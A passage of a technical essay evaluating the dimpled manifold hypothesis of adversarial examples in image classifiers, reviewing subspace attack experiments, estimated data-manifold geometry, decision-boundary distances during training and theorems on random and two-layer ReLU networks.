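The predictions for random subspaces depend on the assumption that networks are locally linear, but Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the same scaling directly in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They ran PGD attacks that could alter an image only within a randomly chosen subspace. One way they chose the subspace was to let the attack change only a random subset of the image's pixel values. They drew a new subspace for each image and repeated the attacks for many subspace dimensions and limits on perturbation size, on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

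With fewer dimensions available, the attacks needed a larger perturbation to succeed equally often. For L2 attacks, the success rate turned out to depend almost entirely on a single quantity,

ε × √(dim V / n),

where ε is the size limit and dim V is the dimension of the subspace. When they plotted the success rate against this quantity, the curves for different dimensions nearly coincided.

They show that a linear classifier gives the same rule. If the score is wᵀx + b and the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the distance from x to the boundary within the subspace is |wᵀx + b| / ‖wᵀU‖. The projection of w onto a random subspace of dimension d is about √(d/n) times as long as w, so this distance is about √(n/d) times the distance in the full space. As Godfrey and colleagues note, Fawzi and colleagues had already proved in 2016 that the shortest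 perturbation scales this way.

When d = k, this factor is the chance baseline. An attack on CIFAR-10 restricted to 128 random directions, chosen without regard to the image manifold, needs a perturbation about 4.9 times the usual size. Shamir and colleagues' attack, restricted to 128 estimated on-manifold directions, needed one 6.2 times the usual size. On MNIST and ImageNet, an attack along random directions would need a larger perturbation than one along the estimated on-manifold directions.

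Godfrey and colleagues took their results as support for the older view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions, though they weren't testing the dimpled manifold hypothesis. They also caution that attackers can probably do better in well-chosen subspaces than in random ones. The estimated tangent space of MNIST appears to be one such subspace, since on-manifold attacks there needed only about half the distance that random directions would require. If anything, the dimpled manifold hypothesis should predict that on-manifold attacks need a greater distance than random directions.

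### Could the test have failed?

Shamir and colleagues proposed their hypothesis partly because they found earlier explanations untestable, so it is fair to ask which results they would have counted against their own.

The claim that the boundary passes close to the data was almost certain to hold, because the first version treats it as equivalent to the existence of adversarial examples. Every rival explanation also has to account for those examples, so the claim gives no reason to prefer the dimpled manifold hypothesis.

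Random directions easily meet the 45° standard for perpendicularity, so the prediction was safe by that standard before anyone ran an experiment. It could have failed against the chance baseline, and it did on two of the three datasets. The authors attribute the MNIST result to the dataset's simplicity and do not treat the ImageNet result as a problem. They base their conclusion on the small on-manifold effects, which a random subspace would also produce.

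Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, posted a video of more than an hour about the paper on 27 June 2021, within days of its release. He disagreed with the paper, while noting that he was no authority on the subject, and offered an alternative he called the stretchy feature model. He also published his replication code as a notebook, *dimple_test.ipynb* (2021).

### The evidence from artificial data

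The authors' best reply to the chance objection is in the experiments on artificial data that they cut from the second version. They constructed the surface themselves, so they knew its tangent space at every point. They used the same n and k as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so the chance baseline was again 4.9.

Shamir and colleagues measured ratios of 32.8 and 18.1, both far above chance, in the two artificial datasets where the surface was curved. A ratio of 32.8 puts the perturbation within 2° of the perpendicular, while a random direction would be about 12° from it. The on-manifold share of the perturbation's squared length is 0.09%, about 1/45 of what chance would give. A typical off-manifold direction was about seven times as steep as a typical on-manifold one for this surface, and nearly four times as steep for the surface with a ratio of 18.1.

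In the other dataset the surface was flat, and the ratio was 1.0001. The perturbation lay within 1° of the surface, so the network's score hardly changed in any of the 2,944 off-manifold directions. This ratio is as far from chance as the others, but in the opposite direction. It also fits the hypothesis, which predicts no dimples when the surface is flat and a flat cut can separate the classes. However, a later theorem shows that networks trained on flat data can still remain steep off the surface.

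These results are much better evidence than those from photographs. They show that training can produce a gradient with a far smaller component along the data surface than chance would give, and that whether it does depends on the shape of the data. Neither excess linearity nor a simple count of dimensions predicts a ratio of 32.8 on one surface and 1.0001 on another with the same n and k. The random-subspace objection therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis as an account of how networks can behave.

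Artificial surfaces are relevant to photographs only if the surface of photographs resembles them. Under the hypothesis, steepness off the surface helps when the data curve through the input space or the classes are thoroughly mixed. The curvature of the artificial surfaces was a design choice, and nobody knows whether natural images curve as much. If the artificial data were a good model of photographs, the CIFAR-10 ratio should have been near 18 or 33, but it was 5.59. Either photographs differ from the artificial data in a way that affects the ratio, or the autoencoder gave the wrong tangent space.

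### How good are the estimated surfaces?

The autoencoders' large reconstruction errors give some reason to doubt the tangent spaces. Shamir and colleagues report that reconstructed images are on average 2.1 from the originals for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet. The unrestricted adversarial perturbations in their experiments measure about 1, 0.3 and 0.15. The reconstruction error is about 26 times as long as the perturbation whose angle they wanted to measure on CIFAR-10, and about 260 times as long on ImageNet. The average CIFAR-10 reconstruction is also about 40% as far from its original as one random image is from another, based on distances Shamir gave in his lecture.

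It is unclear how far to trust these figures, because the paper also gives mean squared errors of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0001. If those are ordinary averages over the coordinates, the reconstructions are on average at most about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9 from the originals. One set of numbers must be on a different scale. Even the smaller distances exceed the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so only the MNIST estimate would be accurate to within the length of a perturbation.

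A large reconstruction error causes two problems. The first is that "off-manifold" no longer means off the surface of natural images, as the hypothesis requires. The real image lies off the estimated surface, often by much more than the perturbation moves it. An autoencoder with a short code tends to lose fine detail, and the authors say that compression mostly removes some of the high spatial frequencies, which carry that detail. Fine texture varies between photographs and may help to identify an object, but these experiments count any change to texture that the decoder cannot reproduce as off-manifold. A network that used such texture would appear to have a gradient perpendicular to the data even if that gradient lay along the true surface of natural images.

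The second is that the arrows describe the estimated surface at the reconstruction x′, while the attack starts from the original x. This matters if the surface curves noticeably between the two points, because the on-manifold directions at x′ and x then differ. On a circle of radius 20, for example, moving 7.88 turns the tangent by about 23°, but nobody knows the corresponding radius for photographs.

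Work on measuring data manifolds suggests that this gap will be hard to close. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) point out that quantities such as curvature can rarely be observed for realistic data, and that even the manifold's dimension is uncertain. To get reliable values, they adapted two image sets, dSprites and COIL-20, so that each object changes only in known ways, such as rotation, scale and position. They applied these changes in small steps and calculated the geometry from the differences between neighbouring images. Their manifolds have at most four dimensions, whereas Shamir and colleagues assumed 128 for CIFAR-10.

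Dimension matters because of a theorem by Genovese and colleagues that Koulakis and Seibold discuss. With N slightly noisy samples from a smooth surface of dimension k, even the best possible method has a worst-case error that shrinks no faster than

(1/N)^(2/(2 + k)).

Halving the error requires multiplying the number of samples by 2^((2 + k)/2). This factor is 8 for k = 4, 512 for k = 16, and 2⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, for k = 128. The theorem covers the worst case among surfaces that meet its conditions, and natural images may well be much easier. But it shows that we can't assume an autoencoder trained only on CIFAR-10's pictures of planes and cars has found a 128-dimensional surface accurately.

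The choice of k adds to the uncertainty, and Shamir and colleagues say their method may overestimate k. A larger k lowers both R and the chance baseline, so neither figure is very informative alone, and comparing them might give a different result for a different k.

There is some evidence that the estimated directions are meaningful. Displayed by itself, the on-manifold part of a perturbation often showed a sensible change towards the target class. When the attack turned an MNIST 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the two loops. When it turned a CIFAR-10 plane into a ship, the on-manifold part turned the grass blue, like the sea. The off-manifold part looked like faint noise around the object. This contrast comes partly from the method, since a decoder trained on planes and cars can produce only changes that look somewhat like parts of such pictures. But a random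 16-dimensional subspace would not contain a pattern that opens the loops of an 8. The ImageNet pictures are less helpful because even the on-manifold perturbations are too small to make a visible difference in such large images.

Inaccurate estimates of the tangent spaces could hide a large effect. If the true ratio on CIFAR-10 were 32.8, as on the first artificial surface, and about three-quarters of the 128 estimated directions were wrong and pointed off the true surface at random, the measured ratio would fall to 5.59. Errors that large are conceivable with reconstructions as poor as those reported, so the chance-level results on photographs don't show that the hypothesis is false.

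By the same reasoning, if the old picture of walls were right and the true ratio were 1, about 97% of the estimated directions would have to be wrong for the measured ratio to reach 5.59. This is much harder to believe, especially given the pictures of altered digits and planes. The measurements on photographs are therefore reasonably good evidence against vertical walls, but they can't distinguish a network that training has made steep off the surface from one whose score is about equally steep in every direction.

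## Does the boundary first approach the data and then bend around it?

The dimpled manifold hypothesis claims that the boundary first moves quickly toward the data, in a clinging phase, and then slowly bends around it, in a dimpling phase. The angle of a perturbation on a trained network does not show whether this happened. Shamir and colleagues tested the claim on photographs by measuring the average distance from the images to the boundary after each epoch. The distance fell and then leveled off, as they predicted. However, in high dimensions the boundary is already close to the data before training, and an independent study found that the distance first rises, then falls, and keeps falling late into training.

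### The distance curve

In their first version, Shamir and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, one for the even-numbered classes (planes, birds, deer, frogs and ships) and one for the odd-numbered classes (cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks). At the end of each epoch, they used PGD to push 100 randomly chosen images, including misclassified ones, across the boundary and averaged the distances. This slightly overestimates the true distance, because the attack stops only once the label has flipped. The average fell during the initial epochs and then stayed roughly the same.

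The merged labels make the test easier for the hypothesis to pass because they scatter both classes across the data surface, as the clinging argument requires. The second version drops them and repeats the measurement with a ResNet50 trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The authors interpret the new curve the same way.

The flat part of the curve is weak evidence for dimples. The authors expected it because shallow dimples should hardly change the average distance, but a boundary that had stopped moving would produce the same flat line. Distance also doesn't show which side of the boundary a point is on. In the earlier sine example, the boundary is the wave z = −sin(2πx)/G. Turning it upside down puts every point on the data line on the wrong side, so accuracy drops from 100% to zero, but every distance to the boundary stays the same. A network could therefore dimple its boundary enough to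 move every point to the other side without changing the average distance.

Accuracy would rise as the boundary bends around the data, but it rises during training under every account of adversarial examples. A more direct test would be to move off the estimated surface in a fixed perpendicular direction and check whether the boundary lies below the images of one class and above those of the other.

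The falling part of the curve is ambiguous too. The attack searches for a short route in any direction, so the curve would also fall if the score became steeper equally in all directions, or if the boundary consisted of walls that moved closer to the images. Distinguishing these cases from clinging would require tracking the norm ratio R over the epochs along with the distance.

### The two phases of learning

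Shamir and colleagues also cite a precedent for training in two phases, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby's 2017 paper *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much a network's layers reveal about its inputs and labels, a quantity called mutual information. As Shamir and colleagues paraphrase the paper, the network first gains information about the inputs and only later about the desired outputs.

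In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account, the layers gain information about the labels in a short early phase, then lose information about the inputs in a much longer compression phase. The network therefore learns the labels early, whereas in the dimpled picture most of the sorting of individual examples happens late.

The compression phase is disputed. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues argued in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that it depends mainly on the type of unit in the network. They found compression with units whose output levels off at both ends, such as tanh, but generally not with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They also found no clear causal link between compression and how well a network performs on new data. ResNet50 uses ReLU units, so on their account it is unlikely to show the second phase.

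Even if both phases were real and universal, we could infer little from them about the boundary. Mutual information of this kind depends only on the values a network computes on the data. In the sine example, the scores on the data line don't depend on G, so they carry the same information whether the boundary is a set of walls or a dimpled sheet. The analogy is at best a reminder that training can have distinct stages.

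### An untrained boundary is already close

The intuitive account of clinging starts with a random boundary that passes well above or below the data. In their second version, Shamir and colleagues concede that in high dimensions, the boundary of an untrained network already lies close to the images.

The reason is easiest to see for a linear score, w·x, where w points in a random direction. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. Random directions are nearly perpendicular when the number of dimensions, n, is large, so this absolute cosine is only about 0.8/√n on average. The table gives the exact average for small n and this approximation for the rest.

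| Input | n | Average distance as a share of ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Point in a plane | 2 | 64% |
| Point in a room | 3 | 50% |
| MNIST | 784 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.2% |

The boundary's clinging to the data may be so easy to see in the two- and three-dimensional demonstrations because the boundary has to move a long way to reach the data.

Real networks are not linear, but theorists have shown that random ones behave much the same. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights and a single output, whose sign is the label. (An earlier theorem by Shamir and other co-authors, about attacks that change only a few coordinates, had inspired their work.) They proved that for most such networks and any fixed non-zero input, following the gradient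 flips the sign within a distance of about

‖x‖/√n,

up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, so it doesn't depend on a data manifold at all. But it requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

The proof compares the size of the network's output with its steepness. If x is rescaled to have length √n and the weights have their usual scaling, the output is very unlikely to exceed about √(log n). The gradient's length stays above some constant throughout a ball around x whose radius is a constant times √(log n). Moving against the gradient across that ball therefore lowers the output by more than its starting value, and the sign changes.

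Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the condition that layers shrink. Their theorem covers networks of fixed depth in which no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. It is enough, for example, that each width is polynomial in every other. With probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient of length at most

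c‖x‖√(log(1/δ)/n)

flips the sign, where c depends on the depth. They show that such a network is almost linear in a fairly large ball around x, so the argument for a linear score carries over.

Some limit on depth is necessary, because Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random network with at least n³ layers, and widths in a suitable range, computes an almost constant function, which has no nearby boundary to cross. For CIFAR-10 that would take about 29 billion layers, so the exception hardly matters in practice. It matters more that c grows exponentially with depth, so the theorem gives no useful number for a network of fifty layers. ResNet50 is also convolutional (it applies the same small filters across the whole image), and neither theorem covers that design. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that a similar result holds for convolutional networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples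 for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) take up that case.

For an image, ‖x‖/√n is the root-mean-square of the pixel values, so it cannot exceed 1 when they run from 0 to 1. If it is 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, a random linear score with two classes would put the boundary about 0.4 away on average. With ten classes and a random linear score for each, the distance is about half that, because the two highest scores tend to be close together. The trained CIFAR-10 network in Shamir and colleagues' attacks had an average adversarial distance of about 0.3. These are rough figures for different networks, but they suggest that the boundary needs to move little or no closer to the images during training.

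Shamir claims that the average adversarial distance is about 1 in any dimension. A random linear score, with no training and no dimples, also has an average distance that doesn't depend on the dimension, because adding pixels doesn't change an image's root-mean-square value.

The direction is also unremarkable, because in the random networks that Bartlett and colleagues study, the gradient at a fixed input is equally likely to point any way. Its norm ratio R should therefore be close to the chance baseline, which for CIFAR-10 is not far below the ratio that Shamir and colleagues measured after training. The boundary of such an untrained network would lie close to the data and meet their 45° standard for perpendicularity, so it fits the hypothesis's description of a trained boundary except that it gets the labels wrong.

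An account of the clinging phase therefore has to explain why the boundary stays close to the data, rather than why it approaches. Training has to turn near-ties between the classes into confident labels, which means increasing the margin m. If the gradient g stayed the same, the distance m/‖g‖ would grow in proportion to the margin, and the boundary would move away from the data. For the boundary to remain close, the gradient must grow about as fast as the margin.

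### What others found when they tracked the distance

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance between images and the decision boundary during training in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, more than a year before the dimpled manifold paper appeared. Their main example was a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. After each epoch, they estimated the distance for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

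They used an attack called DeepFool, which repeats the estimate m/‖g‖. At each step it treats the network as linear, finds the class boundary that would then be nearest, and moves the image there. It stops when the label changes. If the attack failed, they added random noise to the image and tried again. The length of the final perturbation is an upper bound on the true distance, since a shorter perturbation might exist.

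Before training, the images were very close to the boundary, as expected from the random-network theorems. After the first epoch, their average distance from it jumped to its highest level. It then fell, steeply at first and more slowly later, but still noticeably in the late epochs. The curves were about the same for training and test images. In a fully connected network on MNIST, the distance kept shrinking slightly but visibly even after training and test error were almost zero.

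The jump is the opposite of clinging, and it may explain why the paper's curve looked like an approach. The paper describes measuring at the end of each epoch. If its network behaved like this one, the first measurement would already be at the peak, and the curve would omit the untrained boundary, which was closer to the data.

The late fall conflicts with the plateau in Shamir and colleagues' curve, although a sample of 100 images could easily hide a slow decline, and the datasets differ. The 2020 study's abstract lists CIFAR-10 among its datasets, but an appendix defers those results to a future version. A continuing fall can still be consistent with the dimpled picture as a whole. If training keeps making the score steeper off the surface, the dimples become shallower and the average distance shrinks. In the sine example, the average depth of the boundary is 2/(πG), so doubling G from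 10 to 20 halves it from 0.064 to 0.032. But clinging would then continue alongside dimpling, and the claim that they are two separate phases would be wrong.

Other results in the study fit the hypothesis better. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance to it shrank further during training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss pushes the boundary towards the network's mistakes, which is essentially the hammer-blow argument. The distance also shrank for correctly classified images, and images that had just changed sides accounted for only part of this decrease. We would expect such a decrease if the boundary were settling against the whole data surface.

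They also considered two ordinary explanations for the fall in distance and found evidence against both. If the network were overfitting, the test error should have risen, but it was still improving as the distance fell. The other explanation was that the network was too small to classify accurately while keeping the boundary far from the data. But when they replaced half of each batch with PGD examples, the same architectures kept the boundary much further away, and on MNIST the average distance rose slightly. So the fall comes from how the network is trained, as Shamir and colleagues also hold, and not from the architecture alone.

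### Measuring the bends

Distance alone can't show whether the boundary has dents, but newer measurements include its shape. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined trained CIFAR-10 networks of the ResNet family around 100 correctly classified test images, but didn't follow the networks through training. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, for up to 50 directions.

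The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly along this sequence, with most of the growth in the first few directions. It also usually stayed short in random directions between those in the sequence. Flat boundaries could not produce this result. Moving perpendicular to the shortest route to a flat boundary means moving parallel to the boundary and never reaching it. With ten classes, each image has nine rival classes, so a network with linear scores would run out of such directions after nine. The boundary of a real network must therefore bend around the image, at least at distances somewhat larger than that of the nearest crossing.

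These bends may not be dimples, because a boundary can curve for reasons unrelated to individual training examples. Adversarial training provides a test, since the hypothesis implies that it makes the dimples deeper and their turns sharper. Paiton and colleagues found instead that it moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images.

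A defender could reply that the network no longer fits small clusters that its boundary would have to bend sharply around, which Shamir and colleagues mention as a drawback of adversarial training. This would both smooth the boundary and lower accuracy. But it makes the prediction of sharper turns hard to test, because a flatter boundary would also count as support.

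## Why would training leave a network steep in directions the data never vary in?

The dimpled manifold hypothesis requires a score that is steep off the data surface, but Shamir and colleagues gave only an intuitive argument that training produces one. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (NeurIPS 2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved that a simple kind of network does become steep off the surface when the surface is flat. Melamed also co-wrote the dimpled manifold paper, and she and her new co-authors describe their theorem as continuing that work. In their proof, however, the steepness comes from the network's random starting weights, and training does not change it.

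### The setting

The network has one hidden layer of H ReLU units and computes a single score,

f(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_H·max(0, w_H·x),

whose sign is the label. Each weight vector w_i has n entries, which start as independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1/n, a standard choice. Each output weight u_i is +1/√H or −1/√H at random and stays fixed. Training adjusts only the w_i, by gradient descent or its stochastic version, to reduce the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The units have no biases (constants that networks usually add to a unit's input).

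The training data lie on a flat k-dimensional surface through the origin. There can be any number of examples, with any labels.

Real images fit this description only roughly. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 do so in MNIST. The images still vary somewhat in the remaining directions, while the theorem assumes they don't vary there at all.

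### Why the perpendicular weights never change

Consider a training step on one example x_j, with label y_j equal to +1 or −1. If unit i is active on x_j, meaning that its input is positive, the score changes with w_i at the rate u_i·x_j. If the unit is inactive, the score doesn't depend on w_i at all. Gradient descent therefore adds

η · s_j · y_j · u_i · x_j

to the weights of each active unit. Here η is the step size, and s_j = 1/(1 + e^(y_j f(x_j))) is the strength of the loss's push on this example. Everything in front of x_j is a plain number, so each change to w_i is a multiple of a data point. Over the whole of training, the changes add up to a combination of data points.

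w_i is the sum of a part p_i that lies in the data surface and a part q_i perpendicular to it. A combination of data points has no perpendicular part, so training leaves q_i unchanged.

These leftovers determine the slope off the surface. At a point x₀ on the surface, the input gradient is the sum of u_i·w_i over the active units, and its perpendicular part is the sum of u_i·q_i over the same units. Whether a unit is active depends on w_i·x₀, which equals p_i·x₀, so the q_i have no influence on which units enter the sum. They are still independent random draws. Each entry of u_i·q_i has variance 1/(Hn), so with A active units and n − k perpendicular directions, the squared length of the sum is on average

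(A/H) · (n − k)/n.

The theorem states that the length of the perpendicular gradient is at least √½ times the square root of this quantity, with probability at least 1 − e^(−(n − k)/16). For CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072), with k = 128 and half the units active, the typical length is 0.69, and the chance that the length falls below the theorem's bound of 0.49 is at most e^(−184).

An untrained network with the same share of active units would have the same slope perpendicular to the data surface. In those directions, a trained network of this kind is still a random network, much like those in which Daniely and Shacham had found adversarial examples.

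### From a steep slope to a changed label

A large gradient at x₀ does not guarantee that an adversarial example is nearby. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that dividing the output by the gradient's length gives the distance to the boundary only if the step stays within one linear piece. Moving along the gradient can activate units that raise the score again.

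Melamed and colleagues avoid this problem by using the leftovers of all the units, active or not. For a point with a positive score, their perturbation is

z = −α · (±q₁ ± q₂ … ± q_H),

where each sign matches the sign of u_i and α sets the length. Adding z changes the input of unit i by ∓α‖q_i‖² plus some cross-terms between q_i and the other leftovers. The squared length ‖q_i‖² is about (n − k)/n, while the cross-terms together come to only about √((n − k)H)/n, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. If n − k is much larger than H, the first term wins for every unit at once. Units that raise the score then receive less input, and units that lower it receive more.

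The label flips within a distance of

8√2 · |f(x₀)| · (H/B) · √(n/(n − k)),

where B is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label. The direction of z doesn't depend on x₀ apart from its sign, so a single line through the input space flips every point on the surface. This resembles the dimpled picture, in which cats cross the boundary by moving one way and guacamole by moving the other.

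The theorem requires n − k to be at least 32(H − 1)·ln(H²n), which limits the network to 8 hidden units at CIFAR-10's size and about 200 at ImageNet's. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their technique. The bound's constant is also loose. If a quarter of the units count towards B, then for a CIFAR-10-sized input with a score of 1, the theorem guarantees an adversarial example only within a distance of about 46, more than twice the average distance between two CIFAR-10 images. The local estimate, output divided by slope, is about 1.4. The theorem does establish how the distance scales. When k is a fixed share of n, the bound stays proportional to the score as n increases, while the length of an image grows as √n. The score stays modest because the push s_j shrinks exponentially once an example has a confident label.

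### Shrinking the leftovers

If the vulnerability comes from the starting weights, smaller starting weights should reduce it. For starting weights with standard deviation β, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2A(n − k)/H) with high probability. The standard β is 1/√n. Melamed and colleagues show that lowering it to 1/(n√2) keeps the perpendicular gradient below 1/√n, so an attack off the surface would need a perturbation about as long as the image. For CIFAR-10, this means starting weights about 78 times smaller than usual.

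The other remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of ½λ‖w_i‖² per unit to the loss. The loss on the data has no effect on q_i, so only the penalty changes it, multiplying it by (1 − ηλ) at each step. The penalty also shrinks the part of w_i that lies in the surface, but training on the data keeps restoring that part.

How much regularisation shrinks a leftover weight depends on the training settings. Shamir and colleagues trained the MNIST classifier for their angle measurements with a step size of 0.01 and a regularisation strength of 0.0001, for 40 epochs in batches of 200, or 12,000 steps. With these settings, regularisation would shrink a leftover weight by only about 1%.

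Noise may be a third restraint, because noisy examples lie off the data surface and so let training affect how the network behaves there. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) had already estimated how much a network varies in directions that leave a flat data surface, and studied whether noise and the network's depth could limit that variation.

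Both remedies were tested in small experiments that trained every layer, a case the theorem does not cover. In one, a network with 100 hidden units and biases was trained on seven points evenly spaced along a diagonal line in the plane. With default settings, the boundary passed close to the line. Dividing the starting weights by 3, or adding regularisation with λ = 0.005, moved it much further away in the perpendicular direction. A five-layer network gave similar results.

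In another experiment, 25 points formed a grid on a flat sheet in three dimensions. Both remedies, at the same strengths, left the boundary almost perpendicular to the sheet. The dimpled manifold hypothesis rules out such vertical walls, yet the same training data also produced the dimpled boundary.

Melamed and colleagues also measured attack distances in higher dimensions, using a 28-dimensional sphere in a space of 784 dimensions and MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. They trained a three-layer network on each, divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors and attacked 200 points with PGD. Smaller starting weights increased the distance that off-surface and unrestricted attacks moved the points, but had almost no effect on the distance for attacks confined to the surface.

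### Does the steepness develop, or is it left over?

According to Shamir and colleagues, networks develop large perpendicular gradients "to help the training", because a steep score lets the boundary bend gently. In the theorem, the steepness is present before training, which can neither increase nor reduce it. Neither paper compares these two causes, but a small calculation distinguishes them.

Let the data lie on a horizontal sheet at height z = c. Write v_i for unit i's weight on z and b_i for its bias. The unit's input is then

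(the part that depends on the position in the sheet) + c·v_i + b_i.

If c = 0, v_i drops out for every example, so the loss is the same for all values of v_i, as it was for every G in the sine example. A steep score in z therefore cannot lower the loss, and any dimples in the boundary come from the starting weights.

If c = 0.5, the product 0.5·v_i is a constant that adds to the bias. Gradient descent changes v_i by half as much as it changes b_i, so training now alters the slope in z. This happens because v_i acts as an extra bias that shifts the point at which the unit switches on, not because training favors shallower dimples.

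The sheet's height determines whether training can affect the perpendicular slope at all, although the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a difference, since moving the sheet from 0.5 to 0 leaves the shape of the data unchanged. This complicates the published demonstrations, because Shamir and colleagues describe their chessboard sheet as lying at z = 0.5. Melamed and colleagues also placed one of their grids at 0.5, where the theorem doesn't apply because the sheet misses the origin. When they cut the variance of the first layer's starting weights by a factor of 12, the boundary again moved further from the data, though by a smaller amount. They had chosen the starting scale to make the effect milder and easier to draw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of height. The result still suggests that much of what appears in the pictures comes from the starting weights, even where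 training could build up steepness in z.

The two causes also imply different values of the norm ratio R, which is near the chance baseline in an untrained network. If the perpendicular slope is left over from initialization, training changes only the slope along the data. Fitting the labels normally increases that slope, so R should fall below chance. If training develops perpendicular steepness because it helps, R should rise above chance. R was below chance for MNIST and ImageNet and slightly above it for CIFAR-10. These results fit the leftover explanation better, though only loosely.

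The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against leftovers being the full explanation. Two networks with independent starting weights have independent leftovers. In 2,944 perpendicular directions, the cosine between two such gradients is typically about 0.02, so a perturbation built from one network's leftovers should affect the other no more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks did misclassify some of each other's adversarial examples, so at least part of what those perturbations exploited must have come from the data.

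For flat data, the theorem supports the geometry that the hypothesis describes but gives a different cause for it. A network can have a steep slope perpendicular to the data and a nearby decision boundary even if neither benefits the network.

### The flat dataset that showed no steepness

One of Shamir and colleagues' own experiments seems to contradict the theorem. On their flat artificial dataset, the norm ratio was 1.0001, so the perturbations stayed almost entirely on the surface. According to the theorem, the steepness that training leaves in other directions should have pulled them off it.

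Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the theorem bounds the perpendicular slope, while R compares that slope with the slope along the surface. A network can keep its leftover perpendicular slope and still have an R near 1 if it is steep enough along the data. The labelling rule made such steepness more likely. Shamir and colleagues labelled each artificial point by whether the average of its 128 underlying numbers was below one half. If those numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their averages would mostly lie within about 0.03 of one half, and the typical distance along the surface to the other class would be about 1.1.

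This probably isn't enough. With a leftover slope of 0.69, an R of 1.0001 requires a slope of about 49 along the surface, which means a score of around 55 at a typical point. Few networks become that confident, because the gradient of the loss is almost zero long before the score gets that high.

The optimiser is a more promising explanation. Shamir and colleagues trained their artificial-data networks with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. The updates are therefore no longer combinations of data points, so the key step of the proof fails. They also used L2 regularisation, with a strength of only 0.000001. Under plain gradient descent with their step size of 0.001, this would take almost 700 million steps to halve a leftover weight. But they used PyTorch, whose standard version of Adam adds the regularisation term to the gradient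 before dividing, so even a very weak penalty can produce sizeable steps once the network fits the data and the loss gradient has faded.

Once regularised training converges, the leftovers must be zero. At that point the pull of the penalty, λ·w_i, exactly balances the pull of the loss. The pull of the loss is a combination of data points, so w_i must be one too, with nothing left over. This holds for any λ above zero. It is unknown whether the network got close enough to converging for the leftovers to vanish. Retraining it with plain gradient descent and no regularisation would show whether the optimiser had removed them.

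### Curved surfaces

The argument about leftovers applies only if some directions are perpendicular to all the data, and a curved surface may have none. On a circle in the plane, the direction pointing straight out at one point is tangent to the circle a quarter of the way round. Points on the circle span the plane, so training can change every part of every weight vector. Melamed and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open problem and describe their theorem as the special case in which the tangent space is the same everywhere.

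The evidence that training creates steepness is strongest for curved data, the case the theorem leaves open. The two curved artificial datasets gave ratios far above chance. Slope left over from initialization can't easily explain these ratios, because it would stay near its original value in each perpendicular direction. Training must have raised the slope off the surface relative to the slope along it. The theorem therefore neither refutes nor proves the hypothesis's account of curved data.

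### The gap between n and k

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) studied data in which each class consists of clusters, and each cluster lies on its own flat k-dimensional sheet, with a random offset that can point in any of the n directions. Their two-layer network has biases, and both layers are trained.

They call the off-manifold parts of the weights "volatile biases". Within a cluster, the offset is constant, so these weights shift each unit's input as a bias would, much as v_i does at z = 0.5. An attacker can exploit the weights directly by changing the off-manifold coordinates. Unlike in the case of a single sheet, the offsets vary between clusters, so they also carry information about the label.

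Haldar and colleagues argue that in the 2023 setting, the vulnerability disappears if training runs to convergence. With logistic loss, the weights keep growing and their direction approaches a combination of data points, so the leftovers from initialization, which stay the same size, become negligible. This is correct, but convergence is slow. The gradient from an example shrinks exponentially as its score rises, so reaching a score of 20 takes roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as long as reaching 10. The leftovers therefore still matter in networks that people actually train.

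Their own theorem describes the network at convergence, for clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. As the gap n − k grows, the L2 size of an off-manifold attack falls and then levels off, while its L∞ size falls towards zero. In the limit, on-manifold attacks need an L2 size similar to that of off-manifold attacks, or slightly smaller. These are upper bounds, so the true minimum could behave differently, but they don't support the idea that off-manifold attacks can be much smaller than on-manifold ones.

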